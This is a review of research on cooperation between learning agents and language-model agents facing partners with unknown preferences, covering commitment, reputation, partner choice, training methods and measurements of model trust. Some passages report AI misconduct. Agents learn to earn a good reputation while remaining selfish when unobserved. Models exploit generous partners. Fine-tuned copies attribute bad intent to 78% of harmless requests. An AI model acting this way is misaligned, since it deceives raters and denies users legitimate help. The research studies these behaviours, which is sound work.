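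*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that a first mover can lose the advantage of committing if the other player has even a small chance of misreading the choice. Suppose a selfish Ben can bind himself to return Ana's cooperation, and she reads his commitment correctly 99% of the time. If she is certain that he will bind himself, she will dismiss any reading to the contrary as an error and cooperate anyway. He then does better by staying free and defecting. Unless the players randomise, Ana defects in the only equilibrium.

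Most learning agents are also hard to read, because their strategies consist of millions of numbers in a neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has agents write their strategies as ordinary source code. A language model reads the partner's code and writes a strategy in response, then improves it using the results of play. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. Those tests don't show how well the method works against a partner who writes code to deceive. Code also shows what an agent will do in one game, which may not be enough to work out what it values.

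Players' commitments can also clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two assistant programs must agree on a meeting time for their owners. One time is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each program insists on its owner's favourite because it expects the other to give way, they don't meet and both owners get nothing. The paper proposes adding a clause to each program that switches to a better outcome, such as the third time, if the original plans would clash and both clauses name the same alternative. Players lose nothing by adding such a clause if they are sure that nobody will punish them for it.

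### Learning to make agreements

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that can bind themselves to a joint plan without reading each other's code. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit to the whole plan. The environment enforces the plan if all of them commit; otherwise, they all act freely. The agents learn by trial and error what to propose and accept, taking into account how their proposals affect the others' decisions.

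In a prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to cooperate, for a combined payoff of −2 instead of the −4 from mutual defection. Agents that learned independently learned to defect, as did agents that could offer each other payments. The new method also did better than competing methods in a 16-step game on a grid. In a third game, where only one player could gain at a time, the agents learned to take turns once they could commit to several steps at once. In a public goods game with up to ten players, they agreed on more than 99% of joint proposals.

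The agents remained selfish, and without an agreement their probability of cooperating fell to zero. They learned to reject plans in which they would cooperate and the partner would defect, which protected them from exploiters, but they accepted the reverse. A naive partner who offered to cooperate unconditionally would therefore get nothing in return.

One version of the method, used in the public goods game, also penalises proposals during training if they would leave any player worse off than they would be with no agreement. Calculating the penalty requires an estimate of what each outcome is worth to the other players, which would be a guess if their preferences were unknown.

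### Choosing and leaving partners

If Ana can leave Ben after he defects, she can look for a better partner. Suppose 44% of the available partners always return cooperation and the rest always defect. Ana will meet 1.27 defectors on average before she finds a reciprocator, and each will cost her 10 euros. She then gains 5 euros a round, so she recovers the average loss within three rounds.

The search gets harder as others do the same, because reciprocators settle down together while defectors keep returning to the pool. If 22 of the 44 reciprocators in every 100 people have paired off, only 28% of those left are reciprocators. Ana should then expect to meet about 2.5 defectors before finding a reciprocator, and would need about five rounds to recover her losses. Starting with small stakes would reduce those losses.

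She may also leave good partners by mistake. If a reciprocator accidentally defects in 5% of rounds and she leaves after the first defection, they have only a 36% chance of still being together after 20 rounds. If she forgives one defection, the chance rises to 74%, but every selfish partner can exploit her twice.

*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Myagkov and Orbell) notes that partner choice gives people a reason to pose as cooperators and to detect others who do. More information about partners can also help exploiters choose their victims. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) shows this with 32 learning agents that choose partners for a prisoner's dilemma. The agents see a partner's last one, five or ten actions, and in some versions also the partner's identity.

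When agents saw only the last action, adding identity information reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions. Son and colleagues attribute this to defectors having less to learn than cooperators. Few agents choose to play with a defector, so a defector mostly plays the partner it picked and only has to learn to exploit that one. Many agents choose a cooperator, which has to learn separately to retaliate against each exploiter. When agents saw five or ten past actions, they relied less on identity, and mutual cooperation recovered to above 50%.

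Without identities, a longer record slowed the spread of mutual cooperation, which took about 100,000 rounds when agents saw five or ten past actions but happened within about 50,000 when they saw one. The longer record let exploiters tell unconditional cooperators from agents that retaliate, whose histories contain some defections. The agents in this experiment care only about their own rewards, so it shows how information affects learning, not how it helps prosocial agents find each other.

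Son and colleagues matched agents at random with their neighbours in a network and found that mutual defection was more common in densely connected networks. Agents with few neighbours meet the same partners more often, so they have more to lose from retaliation.

### Relying on reputation

Reputation lets Ana learn from other people's experience of Ben before she has any of her own. But Ben can learn to earn a good reputation even if he is selfish. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) puts a single learning agent into a population that rates its members and treats them according to their ratings. Standard learning methods failed whenever success required treating partners differently, and settled on the same action for everyone. This is hard to learn because the reward for helping comes only later, after one agent has rated the help and others have responded to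 the rating. The paper's method builds a model of how the others rate and respond, and uses it to calculate how each action will affect the agent's future rewards. With this method, the agent achieved 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, although it maximized only its own reward. So Ana may not be able to predict from Ben's good reputation, or from a good record in a repeated game, how he behaves when nobody is rating him.

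How much a reputation is worth also depends on the rule behind it. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, compare rules for judging whether someone should have helped another person. The four best-known rules all approve of helping people in good standing and disapprove of refusing them. They differ over people in bad standing:

| Rule | Refusing to help someone in bad standing | Helping someone in bad standing |
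|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Under shunning, anyone who meets a person in bad standing gets a bad reputation, whatever they do. Suppose everyone tries to help everyone in good standing and no one else, but 1% of attempts to help fail and observers get 1% of judgements wrong. In the long run, 98% of people are in good standing under stern judging, but only 34% under shunning. The other 66% are just as willing to cooperate, but they can't easily recover from an early mistake or from meeting someone in bad standing.

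In Smit and Santos's simulations, stern judging was also among the most reliable rules for getting learning agents to cooperate. The agents still had trouble cooperating when help was worth little compared with its cost, unless some of them started out cooperative. In the main simulations, help was worth five to ten times its cost, compared with one and a half times in the running game.

Reputation systems can also exclude people because of the group they belong to. Smit and Santos cite a field experiment on Airbnb, a short-term rental site that displays ratings and profile pictures, in which hosts were less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. In Smit and Santos's model, 90% of agents belong to one group and 10% to another. If the majority always defects, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members.

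## How can learning agents be trained to handle partners with unknown preferences?

A learning agent does not need a list of the types of partner it might meet, whereas an agent with an explicit partner model needs someone to supply one. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually learns to repeat those that bring more reward, a number that represents the material payoff. How it treats an unfamiliar partner then depends on the partners it met and the rewards it received in training.

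Selfish learners usually end up defecting on each other. Suppose Ana and Ben are programs that play the simultaneous running game with a 90% chance of another round each time, and that both start by choosing at random. Ben's choices don't yet depend on Ana's, so she earns an average of 17.50 euros a round by defecting and 7.50 by cooperating. She learns to defect, and Ben does too for the same reason. From then on, neither meets a partner who returns cooperation, so neither can discover that cooperating with such a partner earns more. This happens even though, with a 90% chance of another round, a selfish player has reason to cooperate if it is just 22% confident that its partner will cooperate until the other player defects.

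A designer could instead train agents to be kind by adding a weighted share of the partner's payoff to each agent's reward. In the running game, a weight above two thirds makes cooperating the best choice whatever the partner does, so an exploiter can take advantage of the agent indefinitely. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, adds that agents who never face defection in training will respond to it unpredictably.

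### Random preferences, seen through noise

Baker's solution is to change the agents' social preferences at random from one training game to the next, and to leave the agents unsure what those preferences are. It works as follows:

1. Before each game, the training program divides the agents into random groups. An agent alone in its group cares only about its own payoff. With two agents, this happens in half of the games.
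2. Within a group, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for how much each agent cares about each member, including itself. It then scales each agent's numbers to add up to 1. If Ana draws 0.6 for herself and 0.3 for Ben, her training reward is two thirds of her own payoff plus one third of his. Ben has separate numbers, so he may care about her much more or much less than she does about him.
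3. Each agent sees all these numbers with random errors. The typical size of the errors differs between agents and between numbers, up to a maximum that the designer sets, and each agent knows how large its own errors tend to be. Ana may have a good idea of how much Ben cares about her while he has almost none. She may even be unsure how much her own reward depends on his payoff.
4. For the test, the program removes the social preferences and the errors. Each agent then cares only about its own payoff and knows that the other does too.

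If Ana can't tell whether Ben is a friend, she has to judge from what he does. Baker expected this to teach agents to respond to their partners, and expected that they would keep doing so in the selfish game.

The main experiment used a prisoner's dilemma in which players got 2 each if both cooperated and 0 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got −2. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4, so an agent gains by cooperating in any round if it cares more than half as much about its partner as about itself. That is true of three quarters of the agents who share a group, or three eighths of all agents, so training includes many partners who want to cooperate and many who don't.

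Agents trained only on the selfish game learned to defect every time. Agents trained with random preferences learned to cooperate with copies of themselves in the selfish game, and learned faster when the errors were larger. Their cooperation was not unconditional, since they defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This reciprocity was less stable without errors in training.

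Baker also varied how equally group members shared rewards. When they shared almost equally and saw their relationships without error, reciprocity never emerged. This is probably because each agent already knew whether it had a teammate, and should cooperate, or was on its own, and could expect a selfish partner. However, the experiment's test for reciprocity was lenient. An agent passed if, over ten rounds, it defected at least once more against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator. An agent that cooperated with a constant defector in nine of the ten rounds could pass, although in the running game it would earn 10 euros, compared with 90 for tit-for-tat.

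### Which parts of the method matter?

When Baker gave both agents the same errors, so that they saw identical numbers, they never learned to reciprocate and ended up defecting. Neither agent knew anything the other didn't, so neither could learn anything about the relationship from its partner's moves. When the agents had different errors of the same typical size, they learned to cooperate with each other but often kept cooperating even with a partner that always defected. Agents reciprocated most strongly when one could know much more than the other.

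Replacing some agents, typically 10%, with earlier versions of themselves during training also helped. A population that has learned to cooperate stops producing defectors, and the earlier versions keep some variety in the population.

Baker then tested whether agents could learn from games they only watched. Three agents took turns playing in pairs while all three saw every move. In one test, an agent sat out until the last round and then faced a program that had always cooperated or always defected with others. Agents trained with random preferences and errors usually cooperated with the program if it had cooperated and defected if it had defected. Selfish agents and agents trained without errors never learned to do this.

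In a harder test, an agent could cooperate with an ally for a few rounds, then watched the ally play a constant defector, and then played both of them. The agent had to avoid penalizing the ally for any retaliation against the defector. In some runs, agents cooperated up to 60% more with the ally than with the defector, but they were far from perfect and needed a large share of old versions of agents in training. Baker later found that reputation emerged much more stably when the random preferences could be negative, so that some agents gained from their partners' losses.

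The method had mixed results in other games. In one, three agents had enough food for two. Two agents often learned to cooperate to keep the third away from the food, and in some versions a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths. Most designers don't want this kind of cooperation. In two games about shared resources, random preferences raised the group's total reward, but errors made no difference.

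In the theory of Kreps and colleagues, selfish players cooperate because they are unsure of each other during the game. Baker's agents, by contrast, have no doubts about each other's preferences in the test, and cooperate because of what they learned earlier, when they were unsure. The experiments don't show whether the agents would keep cooperating if they went on learning in the selfish game.

### When uncertainty reduces cooperation

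Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) found in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* that uncertainty made learning agents cooperate less. In their game, two players each have 4 coins and choose whether to put them in a pot. The game multiplies the pot by some number and splits it equally. Contributing increases the pair's total if the multiplier is above 1, and leaves the contributor with more coins if it is above 2. Between 1 and 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

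Agents from a pool of ten met in random pairs, with multipliers between 0.5 and 3.5. In the uncertain version, each agent saw the multiplier with a random error whose standard deviation was 2, which is large for a range only 3 wide. The table shows how often agents contributed. As a benchmark, the last column gives the rate for a selfish player who makes the best use of the noisy reading. Multipliers in training average 2, so this player contributes whenever the reading is above 2.

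| Multiplier | No noise | Noise | Noise, with reputation | Noise, with self-play reward | Benchmark with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 22% | 31% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 25% | 36% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 33% | 45% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 65% | 78% | 77% |

At a multiplier of 3.5, some of the fall was unavoidable, because even the benchmark player contributes only 77% of the time. But the learners contributed about half as often, so they also learned badly from the noisy readings. At 1.5, the 78% contribution rate without noise is odd, since a selfish player should keep the coins. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the learning method may have failed to settle on the selfish answer, or that agents carried over habits from the many games in which contributing pays. Noise may then have lowered contributions by removing a mistake that happened to help the group.

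The reputation system used the stern judging rule, which approves of helping people in good standing and refusing those in bad standing. It left reputations unchanged when the multiplier was below 1. The self-play reward replaced 90% of an agent's training reward with what it would have earned against a copy of itself. Each mechanism restored much of the lost cooperation, but also made agents contribute more at a multiplier of 0.5, where every contribution lost half its value. Agents told the games apart better when both mechanisms were used and half the population were fixed agents that followed the reputation rule. Contributions were then 15% at a multiplier of 0.5 and 91% at 3.5.

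### Why both results can be right

Baker's agents were unsure how much they and their partners cared about each other. They could see and remember their partners' moves, which was useful because one agent often knew more than the other. The agents in the coin game were unsure how much cooperation was worth. They saw only a noisy reading of that value and, in some versions, the partner's reputation. They could respond to a partner's last move only in the versions with reputations, and only through that move's effect on whether the partner's reputation was good or bad.

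Another difference is that Baker introduced errors only during training, while Orzan and colleagues kept the noise in the coin game when they measured cooperation.

In the running game, if Ana doesn't know whether Ben cares about her, she can learn this from his moves. But if she doesn't know whether mutual cooperation pays 15 euros or 8, and can't see what he does, she can only act on her own poor information. Agents seem to learn reciprocity from uncertainty when a partner's behaviour can help to resolve it. Baker's finding that identical errors led to defection supports this, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. Letting agents in the coin game see their partner's last move directly would be a good test. Baker also found that agents generally did better in the selfish game if told, wrongly, that their view of their relationships might be mistaken,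 so doubt during play isn't always harmful.

### Caring about rewards one can't see

Training an agent to care about its partner's reward usually requires giving it that reward as a number. A simulation can supply this number, but outside a simulation, an agent can see what happens to its partner but not how much the partner values it. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) have each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then apply the same prediction to what it sees another agent experience. If reaching an open door has earned an agent a reward of 10, it assumes that reaching one is also worth 10 to its partner.

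These estimates then go into an ordinary social preference. One version is benevolent and values the others' average outcome. Another is averse to inequality. Mohamed and colleagues tested both in three games:

- In Escape Room, three of five agents must each pay 1 to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. The best possible total is 17.
- In Clean Up, five agents eat apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans a river for no reward.
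- In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples that grow back only if some remain nearby. Agents can also fire a beam that costs them 1 and costs the target 50.

The table shows the group's total reward, with the poorest agent's reward in brackets.

| Agents | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 (−0.3) | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| Benevolent, see true rewards | 17.0 (−1) | 1,530 (0) | 657 (1) |
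| Benevolent, estimate rewards | 15.7 (−1) | 1,286 (83) | 416 (9) |
| Inequity-averse, see true rewards | 17.0 (−1) | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |
| Inequity-averse, estimate rewards | 17.0 (−1) | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0) |

Agents could therefore learn to cooperate using estimated rewards, though in Commons Harvest benevolent agents collected more apples in total with true rewards than with estimated ones. One agent took about 560 of those 657 apples. The inequity-averse agents with true rewards did badly there because they fired at each other.

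In Clean Up, benevolent agents with true rewards split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards shared both the work and the apples almost equally. This isn't clear evidence that estimated rewards are better than true ones, because the estimating agents also counted the rewards they expected others to receive soon, so they didn't mistake a cleaner for an agent with poor prospects. The agents with true rewards had no such look-ahead, and without it the estimating agents produced only about half as much.

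The look-ahead also failed in Clean Up when agents could see only a small area around themselves. Inequity-averse agents that relied on it earned nothing, while benevolent agents without it still produced about 1,280 apples.

In Escape Room, the same three agents pulled the lever and bore the penalty every time. Mohamed and colleagues added a running record of how well each agent had done in earlier games, which made further gains worth less to agents who were ahead. In one version, every agent then gained on average, but the total reward fell to about 13. The agents had learned to share the job but not to agree on whose turn it was. Exactly three of them pulled the lever on the first attempt only 18% of the time, no more often than if they had chosen independently.

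### When agents value different things

Judging others by oneself, the habit behind the consensus bias in people, should fail when tastes differ. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in Clean Up by making apples worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. The poorest member of a group was better off when agents estimated each other's rewards than when they saw the true ones, with 101 compared with 1 for benevolent agents and 224 compared with 117 for inequity-averse ones. The two agents who valued apples more ate about as many as the others, even in groups that could see the true rewards. Since no agents used this information, the test can't show how much harm its absence would do.

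Comparing agents' true rewards can also mislead. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the example of two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If this prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, he serves five years and the partner serves three. An agent that compares only the totals will conclude that the betrayer is being treated unfairly. Demir and colleagues instead measure each agent's result on a scale from its own worst (0) to its own best (1), which gives the betrayer a 1 and his partner a 0.

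In games with unequal agents, this change helped cooperation emerge faster. But the scale depends on the best and worst results an agent has had so far, so it can mislead early on. An agent that has had only bad results will appear to be doing well whenever it gets the least bad of them.

None of this helps Ana work out whether Ben cares about her. Estimating rewards deals with uncertainty about what a partner wants for himself, while Baker's method deals with uncertainty about his social preferences. The agents in each of Mohamed and colleagues' groups also trained together and all used the same method, so the results don't show what would happen if a selfish stranger joined them.

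### Combining altruism with fairness

The choice of social preference affects how easily others can exploit an agent. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine altruism and fairness in one formula:

utility = (a × own^r + (1 − a) × other's^r)^(1/r)

The number a is the weight on one's own outcome. If r is 1, the formula is a plain weighted average, and as r falls, unequal outcomes lose value. In one of their experiments, Wei and colleagues used an a of 0.3 and an r of 0.2. Applied to a single round of the running game, those numbers give the following utilities:

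| Outcome for Ana | Altruism only (r = 1) | Altruism and fairness (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 15 | 15 |
| She exploits Ben | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| Ben exploits her | 17.5 | 4.2 |
| Both defect | 10 | 10 |

If Ana is only altruistic, she cooperates even with a defector. When she also cares about fairness, she prefers to match what Ben does, and she cooperates if she thinks there is at least a 28% chance that he will.

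Wei and colleagues applied the formula to agents' total future rewards in a two-player version of Clean Up where attempts to clean failed half the time. Both agents ended up cleaning in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for inequity-averse agents and none for agents that maximised only their own or the group's reward. More altruistic agents cleaned more, and agents more concerned with fairness shared the cleaning more evenly. The agents needed to see each other's true rewards, and they rarely punished free riders.

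Another way to protect a cooperative agent is to teach it both a cooperative and a defecting way to play a complex game, and have it choose between them according to how its partner behaves. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes this method, which is by Lerer and Peysakhovich. The paper's own method has the agent model its opponent, and is meant to produce cooperation without changing anyone's rewards.

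### Learning by watching others cooperate

An agent that will join an existing population could learn from records of how its members treat each other. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, study this for players with private preferences. Members may use a convention, such as a particular series of opening moves, to show a partner what they want. Even a well-intentioned newcomer looks like an impostor if it gets the opening wrong.

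Copying a member's behaviour for the whole game would require far too many recorded games, because the number of possible histories quadruples with every round even if each player has only two actions. Loftin and colleagues propose that the newcomer copy a member only for the first few rounds, until the pair's average play is close to a good outcome. The newcomer then commits to a fixed mix of actions, chosen so that a partner who responds sensibly does at least about as well as before. With two actions, two types and five copied rounds, keeping the error below 10% takes about 36 million recorded games by their formula. Copying 20 rounds would take more than ten billion times as many. These figures are for a worst-case guarantee, so fewer games might be enough.

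The method assumes that members of the population adapt, doing nearly as well as if they had known the best single action in advance. If they don't, one wrong move may bring permanent punishment. The method also needs records that include each player's preferences, which outside observers rarely have.

It doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma either. Loftin and colleagues count a pair as successful if it does about as well as it would in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. For two selfish players in the running example, that means 10 euros each. For two prosocial players who prefer to cooperate when their partner does, it could mean 15 euros each, in which case watching how others reach that outcome could be valuable.

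### What the designer has to choose

The mix of partners in training acts as the agent's prior. Suppose Ana learns the running game, again with a 90% chance of another round, against a mixture of constant defectors and grim-trigger partners. As before, she does best to cooperate first if at least 22% of her partners play grim trigger. If the cooperative partners play tit-for-tat instead, the threshold rises to 74%, because tit-for-tat forgives. She can defect once to see what kind of partner she has, then restore cooperation with little loss. A designer who trains her with forgiving partners may therefore get an agent that defects first with every new partner.

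Training with varied partners helps only if the agent can observe something that distinguishes one partner from another. An agent that can't see or remember what its partner did can't reciprocate, however many types it meets. Information that exists only in the simulator, such as the partner's true reward, may be useful in training, but the designer should check that the finished agent doesn't depend on it. The designer should also test the agent with the same limited view it will have in use, since a narrow view was enough to ruin one of the best methods in Clean Up.

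High rewards within a group that trained together are weak evidence of how its members would treat an outsider. Baker's tests with constant cooperators and constant defectors are a better start, but they leave out clever exploiters, which may cooperate until shortly before the end or defect every fourth round in the hope that the agent will tolerate it. A useful test would include both kinds of exploiter, a willing partner who sometimes defects by accident, and agents from a separate training run. It would also count the euros lost to exploiters separately from those lost by turning away willing partners, because an agent that always defects loses nothing to exploiters.

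## How do language-model agents treat partners whose preferences they do not know?

People increasingly use language-model agents to deal with other people and agents, usually giving them instructions in ordinary words and no list of partner types. Researchers study how these agents treat strangers by measuring what they expect others to do, how much weight they seem to put on others' payoffs, and how their choices change as they get more evidence. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Here, words such as "expect" and "care" describe a model's answers and choices, since nobody can read its preferences directly.

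### What do models expect of strangers?

A model's answer to a single question about strangers may depend heavily on the examples in the prompt. Yan and colleagues get round this by asking the same model repeatedly about the trust game, with each answer shaping the next question:

1. The model sees what five trustees received and what they returned.
2. It predicts what share the next trustee will return.
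3. A program creates five new trustees, who return each dollar with a probability equal to that prediction.
4. The model sees only the new trustees and predicts again, for 30 rounds in all.

Each prediction combines the five cases with the model's own assumptions, so over many rounds the predictions drift away from the first cases and towards those assumptions. Suppose a model follows the Beta rule that Ana used earlier, with a prior centred on 37% and worth 17 dollars of evidence. The five trustees receive 75 dollars in total, so each prediction moves on average 17/(17 + 75), or about 18%, of the way to 37%. If the chain starts at 90%, the average prediction is 80% after one round and 38% after twenty.

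Yan and colleagues ran 270 such chains for each of 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to what people return in experiments, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected people to return less than they do. Such pessimism can be expensive. An investor breaks even when the partner returns a third, so an agent that underestimates people by only five percentage points would see a profitable investment as a losing one.

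The method measures a model's average expectation better than its uncertainty. The chain reproduces the whole prior if each prediction is a random draw from the model's probability distribution over possible answers. If the model instead always gave its best estimate, the predictions in the example above would have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, compared with 11 for the prior.

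In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues described the investor to GPT-4.1. They varied warmth (roughly, good intentions) and competence:

| Description of the investor | Share GPT-4.1 expects the trustee to return |
|---|---|
| Neither warm nor competent | 18% |
| Competent only | 20% |
| Warm only | 35% |
| Warm and competent | 45% |

For descriptions of occupations and famous people, the average prediction ranged from 30% to 45%, and ratings of warmth and competence explained 81% of the variation. These predictions measure how well GPT-4.1 expects others to treat each kind of investor, not how far it would trust that investor to repay a favour.

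### Where do the expectations come from?

In *Social Priors* (October 2026), Kumar, Eilender and Anderson tested whether a model picks up expectations from what it reads about people. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented articles, reports and forum threads about why people use AI assistants. Most users wanted to help others in one set of documents and to exploit others in another, but the tasks and settings were the same.

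The copies then played a trust game with 10 dollars to invest. Some saw a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the partner had been either generous or exploitative. In one version, a random device instead of a person decided how much to return, but another participant still received the rest.

| Partner and record | Sent after reading about helpful users | Sent after reading about exploitative users |
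|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| User of an AI assistant, generous | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Device, generous | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person, exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Device, exploitative | $5.40 | $7.20 |

The copies that had read about exploitative users gave almost nothing to a person with a bad record but most of their money to a device with the same record, so their distrust was specific to people. The other copies made a different mistake by sending nothing to a person after three exploitative exchanges but 4.30 dollars after ten, even though ten are stronger evidence.

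The training seems to have changed more than the models' forecasts. When the partner was an AI user with a generous record, both kinds of copy expected about 15 dollars back from an investment of 10, yet one sent more than twice as much as the other. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B, this time without a record of the partner's behavior. The copies that had read about exploitative users expected slightly more back from a stranger than the others did (13.20 dollars versus 12.60) but sent much less (1.10 versus 3.40). They may have come to care less about the partner or to dislike the risk more, but an experimenter who looked only at transfers would have attributed the whole difference to distrust.

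A strong enough prior can also make an agent ignore evidence. Kumar and colleagues gave the Qwen copies requests that could serve good or bad ends. The copies that had read about exploitative users attributed bad intent to 99% of these requests, whether the user's five previous requests had been kind or exploitative. They also attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies.

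### What do models seem to care about?

Researchers who estimate a model's social preferences from its choices have to allow for the possibility that it chooses badly. Suppose a model immediately defects against a partner who plays grim trigger in the running game, with a 90% chance of another round. If the model plans ahead perfectly, it must be spiteful, with a weight below −0.58 on the partner's payoff, because even a selfish player would earn more by cooperating. But a selfish model that considers only the current round would also defect.

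Random choices cause a similar problem. Suppose a model cooperates in 10% of identical one-shot games. A researcher who assumes the model makes no mistakes can explain this only if the model is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, with a weight of two thirds. But a selfish model that picks at random a fifth of the time would also cooperate in 10% of games.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates a model's preferences and errors together. Its formula weights the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and an environmental outcome. It also allows for the possibility that the model chooses inconsistently, discounts later rounds, looks only one round ahead, repeats its last action or picks at random. The method then searches for the combinations of weights and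 decision patterns that make the observed choices most probable.

The October 2026 study used 500 scenarios in each of three games: a public goods game, a game about preventing a shared loss, and a game about using a shared resource. The full formula was better at predicting choices in held-out scenarios than a version that assumed near-perfect planning and choice. But different mixtures of preferences and errors can fit the same choices, so the estimates don't cleanly separate the two.

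Abels and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They also gave the models standard choice tests, including the kind psychologists use to measure social value orientation. All three models valued the partner's money about as much as their own in those tests, but put almost no weight on it in the games. In the running game, a model with the preferences measured in the tests would cooperate with anyone, while one with the preferences measured in the games would cooperate with no one. The gap remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

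The models could put others first when instructed to. When told to care only about the partner's money, they gave it about 93% of the total weight they placed on money, compared with 5% when told to care only about their own. Some instructions carried over less well from one game to another. When models were told to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the shared-loss game but 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

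The prompt in every game included the rule the partner would follow, so the study does not show how the models would treat a partner whose behaviour they had to predict. If a model were wrong about its partner, researchers using this method could mistake the false belief for a preference.

Apparent generosity may also be a habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026), six copies of a model each started with 40 units and could put some into a pool over ten rounds. The target was 120 units, or 20 each if shared equally. If the pool fell short, they all lost the units they had kept with a known probability.

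When that probability was zero, a contribution cost the giver and helped nobody, so no concern for others could justify it. Four of the five models contributed anyway:

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | When told that only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
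| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

With the ordinary prompt, four of the models also contributed about the same amount whether the risk was 10% or 100%. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually say, when asked, which strategy would earn more on average, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk. Someone who saw only the high-risk games would have thought these models were cooperating sensibly.

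### Do they learn from what a partner does?

The same experiment grouped each model with five programs that never contributed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave an average of 13.6 units while the target still seemed possible and 0.2 once it was out of reach. Qwen3-235B gave 17.8 units before that point and another 12.1 after it, though no belief about its partners could justify the later contributions. Some models also took advantage of generous partners. When grouped with five copies of Grok 4.20, which gave generously, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units, about half an equal share.

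In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tracked trust round by round as Gemini 3.1 Pro agents played a Cournot game, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Their two-firm example has the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns 25 if both produce 5 units and about 28 if both cut output to 3.75. If only one cuts output and the other produces the amount that maximizes its own profit, the first earns about 21 and the second about 32.

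Both agents began with an output of 5. In the second round, one cut its output to 4 and earned 24 points instead of 25, a small concession much like starting a relationship with small stakes. It then cut to 3.75, and by the fifth round the other agent had done the same. When the experimenters later made one firm overproduce, the other raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after its partner cut back sharply. In the ninth of ten rounds, one agent increased its output, and in the last round play was selfish.

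Yao and colleagues describe this as a weight on the partner's payoff that rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. But if the weight disappears when no future rounds remain, it looks more like strategic cooperation than concern for the partner. The prompt also matters, since agents whose prompt mentioned only the current round soon settled on selfish play. In a companion game, the cooperative prompt explained the benefit of holding back and told the agent to match a cooperative partner and punish an exploiter, so the agent reciprocated partly because it was instructed to.

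Agents that didn't know a partner's payoffs assumed those payoffs were the same as their own, which resembles the consensus bias in people. This worked when the firms were alike, but when the firms differed greatly, the agents stopped cooperating and each played its own best response.

How well models learn about a partner also depends on whether they treat cooperation as a source of information. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, October 2026) studied this with partners who might be unreliable rather than unkind. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model had to make three decisions in a row about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The scenarios stated all the relevant costs and probabilities, so the best choices could be calculated.

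| Model | Scenarios with all three choices optimal | Chose to learn when it was worth the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 12 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 1 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0 of 15 |
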